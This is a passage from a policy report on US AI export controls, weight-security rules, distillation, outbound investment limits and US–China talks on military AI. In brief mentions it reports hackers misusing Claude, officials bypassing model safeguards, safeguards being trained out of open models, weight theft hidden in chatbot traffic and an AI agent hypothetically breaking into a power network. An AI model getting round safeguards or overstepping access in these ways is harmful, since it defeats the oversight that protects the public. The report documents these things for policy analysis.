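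BIS did not want to control a closed model if anyone could download a better one. A note to 4E091 therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. Developers could work out this threshold themselves or ask BIS, which would take technical advice from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out that the threshold could rise as open models improved.

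If someone had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold would have risen to that level. The hypothetical closed model in the table, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would then no longer have needed a license.

BIS wrote that it meant to exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the exemption in the note depended on how much computation was used to train each model. Read literally, a closed model above the original threshold would still have needed a license even if a more efficient developer had published an equally good or better model trained with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, because that number is below the threshold. This mattered because Chinese developers were getting good results with little computation.

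A company could also turn an open model into a closed one by training it further. BIS allowed this without a license up to a limit. In its explanation of the rule, BIS gave the limit as 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The law firm WilmerHale instead reported 10²⁵ or 10 percent, and another firm, ArentFox Schiff, reported 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25 percent.

### Who could have the weights

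BIS would by default have denied a license to export model weights to any company headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners exempt from chip quotas. That included companies from China, but also those from India, Israel and Poland. BIS was stricter with weights than with chips because anyone who obtained a model's weights, such as a terrorist group, could keep using the model forever and pass on copies.

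Companies from the United States and the partner countries could send weights to one another without a license and could store them in most other countries. For example, an American cloud company could keep a model in its own data center in Warsaw but could not give the weights to a Polish company.

Companies had until January 2026 to meet the security standards required for the exemption, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces. They had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used and have an outside auditor check their security every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access.

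Companies also had to limit how quickly data could leave any system connected to the weights. If the rate was high enough for a thief to extract a whole model within six months, the system could offer only a narrow interface, such as one that accepted questions and returned answers. A model with a trillion one-byte weights could leak out in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 word fragments a second. A popular chatbot writes much more than that, so a thief could hide the theft in its ordinary traffic unless the operator controlled exactly what the interface could send.

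These standards were probably the most useful part of the control on weights, because a license requirement does not stop spies from stealing weights, and BIS thought that companies already guarded their best closed models closely. But a developer that kept its weights in the United States was not exporting anything and did not have to meet the standards, even though Chinese spies could try to steal the weights there too.

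### Models trained abroad

BIS also used a new foreign direct product rule to claim authority over closed-weight models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. If an Emirati company had trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to Egypt. A Chinese company that trained such a model in a rented Malaysian data center would have needed a license to send the weights to China.

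Gibson Dunn said this claim had "breathtaking scope" because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. It doubted that foreign developers would know about the rule or obey it. An encrypted file sent across a border over the internet is also harder for customs officers to detect than a crate of servers.

Cloud providers in the United States were also warned to ask customers about plans to export a model when a local subsidiary of a foreign company, such as an Indian one, rented chips to train one above the threshold. A provider that ignored the risk could be liable for helping to break the law.

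Chinese companies could easily avoid the foreign direct product rule by staying below the threshold or by publishing their models' weights. DeepSeek's V3 had been below the threshold by a factor of thirty. Published weights did not need a license, wherever the model was trained, and many Chinese developers were already publishing theirs.

The control on weights formally took effect on January 13, 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the whole Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply.

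### Chatbots and programming interfaces

The Biden administration restricted where companies could store a model but not who could use it over the internet. A customer in a quota country could still use the most advanced American models through a chatbot or a programming interface, which lets software send requests to the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this access would spread the benefits of AI while keeping the weights secure. According to AGORA, data centers with trusted status could also keep offering it unless the US government placed the same restrictions on computing in the United States.

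This distinction was reasonable because a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, maintain safeguards and close accounts, but loses that control when somebody else has the weights. A license requirement for every foreign user would also have hurt American companies in markets where Chinese firms could easily replace them.

But the distinction between controlling a model's weights and controlling its use depended on companies noticing misuse. The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 did not need its weights, and they used it even though Anthropic did not offer it in China.

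The Trump administration briefly went much further than Biden had. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) states that the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Biden's rule on model weights had exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and partner countries.

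Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but took the models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). An online service cannot easily check every customer's citizenship, so an order to block foreigners can cut off Americans too.

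The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The episode showed that Washington could control access to a model within days, without a computation threshold or a new law. It also showed how disruptive such an order could be, since British hospitals were subject to the same restrictions as Chinese spies.

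### Why open weights were exempt

Biden's 2023 executive order also required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), carried out the review. The department's announcement of the review, *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*, said that open weights could make AI available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits and speed up safety research, but could also increase the harm from advanced models.

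In its review, published in July 2024, NTIA acknowledged that a bad actor could train the safeguards out of an open model and distribute the result. It also noted that developers could not withdraw weights once they had released them, or see what people did with them. People could get around the safeguards of closed models too, but open models had far fewer to begin with.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* nevertheless advised against immediate restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became serious enough. The evidence would include the gap in ability between open and closed models, because publishing a weaker model adds less danger if closed models can do much more. The government still had to build the skills to do this monitoring properly.

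BIS followed the same reasoning in January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, whose developers used more computation and had better, secret training methods. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It pointed to small companies that had used open models to build some of the best translation tools, and to independent researchers who could examine the models for dangers.

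### The Chinese military's use of Llama

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built to answer questions about military matters. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research organization. They had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters, and hoped to use ChatBIT to analyze intelligence and support commanders' decisions.

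When the paper attracted attention in the United States that November, critics of open models treated it as proof that American companies were helping the PLA. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use and that it had not given the PLA permission. But Meta could not enforce those terms against a Chinese military institute that already had the weights.

The case is good evidence that PLA researchers will use an American model if they can download it, but it offers much less evidence about whether Llama made China's military stronger. The researchers trained the model on only about 100,000 military dialogues. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether any unit was using it.

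An export limit at 10²⁶ operations would not have covered the original Llama model, which took at most about 1.6 × 10²³ to train. Even a ban on publishing American weights would have had a limited effect, because Chinese companies were already releasing better models than the one the researchers used, and by 2025 the PLA was mostly asking for DeepSeek's models.

### Training on a rival's answers

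A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In a technique called distillation, it sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers' terms of service generally forbid rivals from distilling their models.

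Distillation can take very little computation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, written mostly by its R1 model, to improve a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. If the examples averaged 5,000 word fragments, one pass through them took about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the computation Meta used to train the original.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. That September, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not deliberately done so when training V3, but that the web pages in their data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since people often post chatbots' answers online. Traces of an American model in a Chinese one therefore do not prove that the Chinese company copied it on purpose.

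In 2026, several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". China's Commerce Ministry replied on September 9 that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, used the technique. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

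The best public evidence that Chinese organizations train their models on the output of leading American ones comes from Chinese documents. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) examined more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the organizations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to do this.

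Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. However, the Chinese companies chose to publish those models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers.

Distillation weakens the limits on chips, because a company needs less computing power to copy a skill from another model than to develop it from scratch. Chips are still necessary, because the copying company must first train a capable model and usually needs more than imitation to overtake the model it copies. How much distillation has helped Chinese models is unclear, since the documents show what developers tried but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

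BIS had partly anticipated the problem. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a large American one could therefore have counted as exceeding 10²⁶ operations. But these rules would not have affected Moonshot or DeepSeek if they published their weights, and BIS did not restrict the programming interfaces through which distillation takes place.

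### Strong open models from China

BIS's case for exempting open weights depended on the assumption that closed American models would stay well ahead. That assumption has weakened. In 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described Kimi as just about as good as American technology and reported that American companies were increasingly using Chinese open models because they cost less.

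Restricting American open-weight models would now do little to keep AI from the PLA, which can use Chinese ones. It could even help China, because foreign companies that want to run and modify a model themselves would have fewer American choices. Controlling closed weights still makes sense for models that are clearly better than anything China has, but fewer American models qualify as the best open models improve.

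US export controls also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. The US government can only discourage Americans from using it. Axios reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List and drafted rules against their open models under its powers to protect American supply chains. Two other offices considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

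Officials who wanted to avoid burdening innovation blocked all of these proposals, but several of those officials later left the government. The success of Kimi then revived the proposals. Supporters worry about hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and about cyberattacks. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the leading closed-model companies wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, but the security concerns could still be valid.

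Unlike Biden's controls, which were meant to keep American AI out of China, these proposals are meant to keep Chinese AI out of American companies. A ban on Chinese models would not deprive the PLA of anything, except perhaps indirectly, if Chinese developers lost revenue. The Entity List is also an awkward tool for such a ban, because it restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it, though many businesses would avoid a listed company anyway.

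The Trump administration has so far treated American open models leniently too. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Tech Brew reported that it did not cover open-weight models, perhaps because the administration wanted more American ones to compete with China's. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability afterward cannot take the weights back.

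## Investment limits and talks on military AI

The Biden administration limited American investment in Chinese AI companies, held talks with Beijing and promoted voluntary rules for military AI. These measures addressed problems that export controls could not solve, since American investors could help Chinese companies without exporting any technology, and China's armed forces already had some AI. The administration also ordered American agencies to adopt AI faster.

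### American money and know-how

On August 9, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which let the Treasury regulate American investment in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI, as the White House explained in *President Biden Signs Executive Order on Addressing United States Investments* (2023).

China had plenty of money of its own, so Biden's stated concern was the help that American investors provide along with their money. They advise managers, introduce a young company to engineers and customers, and lend it their reputation. Their backing also makes it easier to get additional financing, a benefit that Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) includes in its summary of the administration's reasoning. Most of this help involves no controlled technology, so investors would not apply to BIS for a license to provide it.

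The Treasury issued its final rule on October 28, 2024, and the rule took effect on January 2, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*. Americans may not invest in the most sensitive Chinese projects and must report investments in a wider group. For AI, the treatment depends on what the Chinese company is developing:

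| AI system | Investment |
|---|---|
| Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences | Banned |
| Designed for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use but outside the ban | Must be reported |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Must be reported |
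| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Must be reported |

The National Law Review noted that the Treasury had chosen the lowest of the reporting thresholds it had proposed, 10²³ operations. A thousand H100s running at full speed would pass that threshold in a little over a day and the ban's threshold of 10²⁵ in about four months. If Chinese companies had developed them, GPT-3 would have been reportable and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen under the ban. DeepSeek's V3 falls between the two thresholds. An American could legally have invested in a company training such a model if the company did not intend it for the military or for surveillance.

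The investment ban starts at a tenth of the computation that triggered Biden's control on model weights. That makes sense because the weights rule was meant to protect models better than anything China had, while the investment rule concerns models that Chinese companies are still developing.

Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule* explains that investors investigate the company and decide for themselves which category it belongs to, without applying for permission, and that they have 30 days to report the deal if the rule requires it. The Treasury can fine those who break the rule and force them to sell. But a start-up may not know how much computation its next model will take, and it has little reason to volunteer that the PLA is a customer.

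The Treasury exempted most purchases of publicly traded shares. This would have left a large gap if the aim had been to cut off money, since big Chinese technology companies raise capital on stock exchanges. The exemption is easier to defend if the aim was to cut off advice, because someone who buys a few Alibaba shares does not advise the company on whom to hire.

The rule probably came too late to change much. CSET found that American investors took part in 17 percent of the investment deals it counted in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, but American venture capital had largely withdrawn from China by the time the Treasury finished the rule. DeepSeek did not need American venture capital, since a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early models. Investors from other countries can also replace American ones unless their own governments stop them.

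Congress nevertheless made the program more permanent. In December 2025 President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defense bill. Biden's program had rested on emergency powers, so a later president could have ended it by revoking an order. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes the act as giving the program its own statutory basis while leaving the executive branch wide discretion over the details.

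The act adds technologies and extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's regime lasted, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The act lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it. The Treasury has until March 13, 2027, to write new regulations. Biden's rules stay in force until it does, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

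### The Geneva meeting

Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

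Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that their policies for protecting technology were not up for negotiation. In the meeting, they explained how the United States was trying to make AI safe and raised concerns about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

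The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another round, and none took place under Biden. The Americans had come to discuss dangerous uses of AI, but the Chinese wanted to discuss the controls, which the Americans had ruled out as a topic. The meeting did give officials on each side a contact on the other. Earlier that month, the State Department had made a narrower request, urging China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

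### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on November 16, 2024, in Lima. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

A false alarm in September 1983 shows the danger of letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. A computer with authority to retaliate might have treated the same signals as sufficient grounds to launch.

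The statement by Biden and Xi does not legally bind either country or any future president. They signed no treaty, defined no terms and agreed on no penalty, and either country could change its policy without telling the other. The statement does create a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon and that diplomats can cite when they ask for something more detailed.

Its scope is also narrow. Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A country could keep to their wording even if AI identified the incoming missiles, estimated their targets and recommended a response to a leader who had ten minutes to decide and no independent way to check the warning.

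Checking compliance would be very hard. Countries have verified many arms control agreements using satellite photographs of silos and submarines, but satellites can't photograph software. Neither government would let inspectors examine its command systems, because an inspection would reveal how to attack them. Even a successful inspection could be out of date the next day, because engineers can install new software quickly.

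Some partial checks are possible. Each government could publish the steps between a warning and a launch and identify which ones require a person. Officers could describe their procedures to each other or demonstrate that two people must act before a launch order goes out. Intelligence agencies might notice if exercises began to run without people in the usual places. These checks would not expose a hidden automatic system, but they would make a misunderstanding less likely.

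The promise required little of either country, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But China had refused similar wording two months earlier, at an international conference on military AI in Seoul, so its agreement in Lima was a real change in its position.

### Competing rules for military AI

The United States had meanwhile been recruiting other countries to its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented a first version in The Hague in February 2023 and a revised one that November. By late 2024, nearly sixty countries had joined, including Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, but China and Russia had not.

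Governments that join the declaration promise to review new military AI systems for compliance with the laws of war, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train operators not to trust a system's output too readily. They also promise to test systems throughout their working lives and to be able to switch off any that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon, and each government judges its own compliance.

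The first version of the declaration had also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped it from the revised version. This made it easier for more countries to sign, but the dropped commitment was the one that mattered most in dealings with China. The declaration did nothing to restrain the PLA and was mainly useful among allies whose forces fight together and need to know how far to trust each other's systems.

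In a 2021 paper for a UN arms control conference, China urged governments to keep humans responsible for military AI and not to seek absolute military superiority through it. China has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. It considers a weapon unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, does not discriminate between targets and changes its own behavior through learning. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, so the ban would affect almost nothing that China or the United States is developing.

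Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 dealt mostly with civilian AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development, clearly referring to the American controls. China asks for the UN to lead AI governance partly because developing countries, many of which resent being shut out of advanced technology, have a majority there. Its foreign ministry was still making that case in September 2026, when spokesman Guo Jiakun called the UN "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

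In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI, but both texts excluded military uses. In February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain endorsed a new declaration. Neither China nor the United States signed it, and by then the United States had also lost interest in such documents.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Controls that could slow China down would not make American forces any better at using AI. On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to help skilled foreign AI workers immigrate, to speed up construction of data centers and their power supply, and to make foreign spying on American AI developers a higher priority for US intelligence. He also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy commercial models more quickly.

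The memorandum also gave the government a larger role in testing AI models. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would test whether new models from willing companies could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop or use biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy would run classified tests, with the Department of Energy covering nuclear and radiological dangers.

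A companion framework limited what the government itself could do. Agencies could not use AI to:

- remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people

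Other risky uses remained legal with safeguards such as testing, human oversight and a written risk assessment. Senior officials could waive some of these requirements. The framework did not prohibit autonomous weapons, which came under an existing Pentagon directive. That directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for some weapons a person may exercise that judgment well before the weapon selects its target.

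Biden's officials argued that clear limits would speed adoption, because officers hesitate to use a tool when they do not know what is allowed. The limits also made the American position in talks more credible, since the US had already written into its own rules the nuclear commitment it was asking China to make. But the limits were presidential policy, not law, and in January 2025 Trump ordered a review of the policies that had followed from Biden's 2023 AI order. A year later, the Pentagon's new AI strategy called for contracts that allow the department "any lawful use" of commercial models.

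### Talks under Trump

The two governments held no dedicated talks on AI in 2025, although Xi named it as a possible area of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea that October. Officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

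Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

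An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, Beijing might think it was an American attack. A prompt call would not prove that it was a mistake, but it would give Chinese officials a reason to investigate before retaliating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

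Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in two ways, first as humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets within an operation that a general had approved.

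China's account was even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the Lima statement remains the firmer of the two, because both governments published the same commitment there.

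### Whether controls and talks undermine each other

Chinese officials have argued since the Geneva talks that Washington cannot seek cooperation on AI while trying to hold back China's AI industry. Some Americans agree. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a China analyst, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that the race for dominance was making both countries less safe and that they should work together. Controls give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that a proposed safety rule is another way to slow them down. They also make Chinese engineers and companies warier of sharing what they know about their models' dangers.

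Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an October 2024 essay. He wanted democracies to use limits on chips to build a commanding lead, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing for military dominance. On this view, China has little reason to accept limits while it expects to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the controls. The plan could also backfire, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind may take more risks to avoid it.

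Biden's officials took the middle position that the United States could restrict technology and still discuss common dangers, as it had negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while CoCom export controls were in force. Bessent has defended a similar combination under Trump, telling CNBC that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead.

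The record gives this position some support. China agreed to the Lima statement two years into the controls. When the Biden administration restricted memory chips sixteen days later, Beijing retaliated with trade measures but did not withdraw the statement. In November 2026 the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead and was warm. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the new curbs would still test the détente.

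However, none of these agreements required either government to give up a weapon, open a laboratory or admit an inspector. An agreement that did would need far more trust, and controls might well hinder it. Nobody has tried to negotiate one, so the evidence from Lima and Shenzhen doesn't show whether they would.

Talks can also weaken controls. Biden's team tried to prevent this in Geneva by keeping export policy off the agenda. The Trump administration has been more willing to bargain over controls. It used H20 licenses as leverage in 2025. That November, it suspended a new rule extending the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed firms, as part of a truce in which China relaxed its limits on rare earths. The AI dialogue now runs alongside the trade negotiations, and Bessent is prominent in both. This makes it easier for China to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety,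 and harder for American officials to refuse on the ground that the two subjects are unrelated.

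## Effects on Chinese AI, American companies and trade

The Biden administration wanted the controls to leave China with weaker AI than it would otherwise have had, but nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Chinese AI has improved enormously since October 2022 and might have improved faster with unlimited Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer may also trail an American one simply because it has less money. Researchers therefore measure what the controls should have affected, mainly China's stock of AI chips and the quality of its models, and argue about how much of the difference the controls caused.

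### Estimates of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed the world's large AI computers and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. In the same data, China's share had peaked at about 40 percent in early 2022. The researchers could not tell whether that peak was real or came from gaps in their data, so the fall during the years of the controls is not strong evidence that they worked. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds, because little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

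Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) used sales estimates, company accounts and analysts' reports to work out who owned the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of these chips' computing power, less than any one of the five biggest American owners. These figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

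ChinaTalk estimates China's supply of AI computing at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and just over a million from foreign data centers. A second ChinaTalk researcher independently estimated how much computing Chinese developers needed to train and run their models, and arrived at nearly the same number. More than a third of the total is rented, so the November 2026 rule on remote access could affect a large part of China's supply.

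In October 2026, Epoch AI published a third kind of estimate, based on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so trade data can show where the chips go next. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

| Estimate | Period | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
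| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Known AI supercomputers, by location |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Legally sold chips, by owner |
| ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | No estimate | About 14% | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus rented chips |
| Epoch AI, imports | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Customs records and Chinese production |

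何 also reported that China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The effect of the controls should be clearest in this difference, because they limit how good a chip Chinese companies may buy, while a lack of money would mainly limit how many.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese government research institute that gave China 39 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31 percent. China's official total suggests a smaller share. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives that total as 788 exaflops in June 2025, or 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second, which is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. If that were 39 percent of the world's capacity, the United States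 would have had the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about five million at the end of 2025. The white paper may describe an earlier year, but it probably also missed much of what American companies own.

National totals also don't show how many chips can work together on one job. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

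*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a rough idea of how much of the gap in computing power comes from the controls. It estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without the controls, and that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Four times the spending and 1.6 times the computing per dollar give the United States an advantage of 6.4 to 1, close to the sevenfold lead cited in *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay by the China analyst Dan Wang.

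On these figures, lifting the controls would still leave a fourfold gap if Chinese spending stayed the same. Spending would probably rise, since companies spend more when they can buy what they want, but money would remain a serious limit. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Official ambitions may differ too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, the goal that leads American developers to build ever larger data centers (Chan 2026).

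### How many months behind

Analysts measure a Chinese model's lag by finding the first American model that did as well on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older. SemiAnalysis found V3 nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 94.1 points to 95.5, which makes the lag about seven months.

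Analysts often compare open-weight models with closed-weight ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results for 2026, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Wang estimated a longer American lead of six to nine months.

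Public tests probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with published questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar ones.

New releases can change the gap within weeks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could cut the gap to "weeks". Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that it ranked fourth in the world on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

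By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the firm's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had probably moved ahead again, though a change in the index could also explain part of the difference. On another index, Kimi had matched an American model within 93 days. Alibaba said in November that its new closed-weight model, Qwen4-Max, rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but a developer's own claim is weaker evidence than an independent score.

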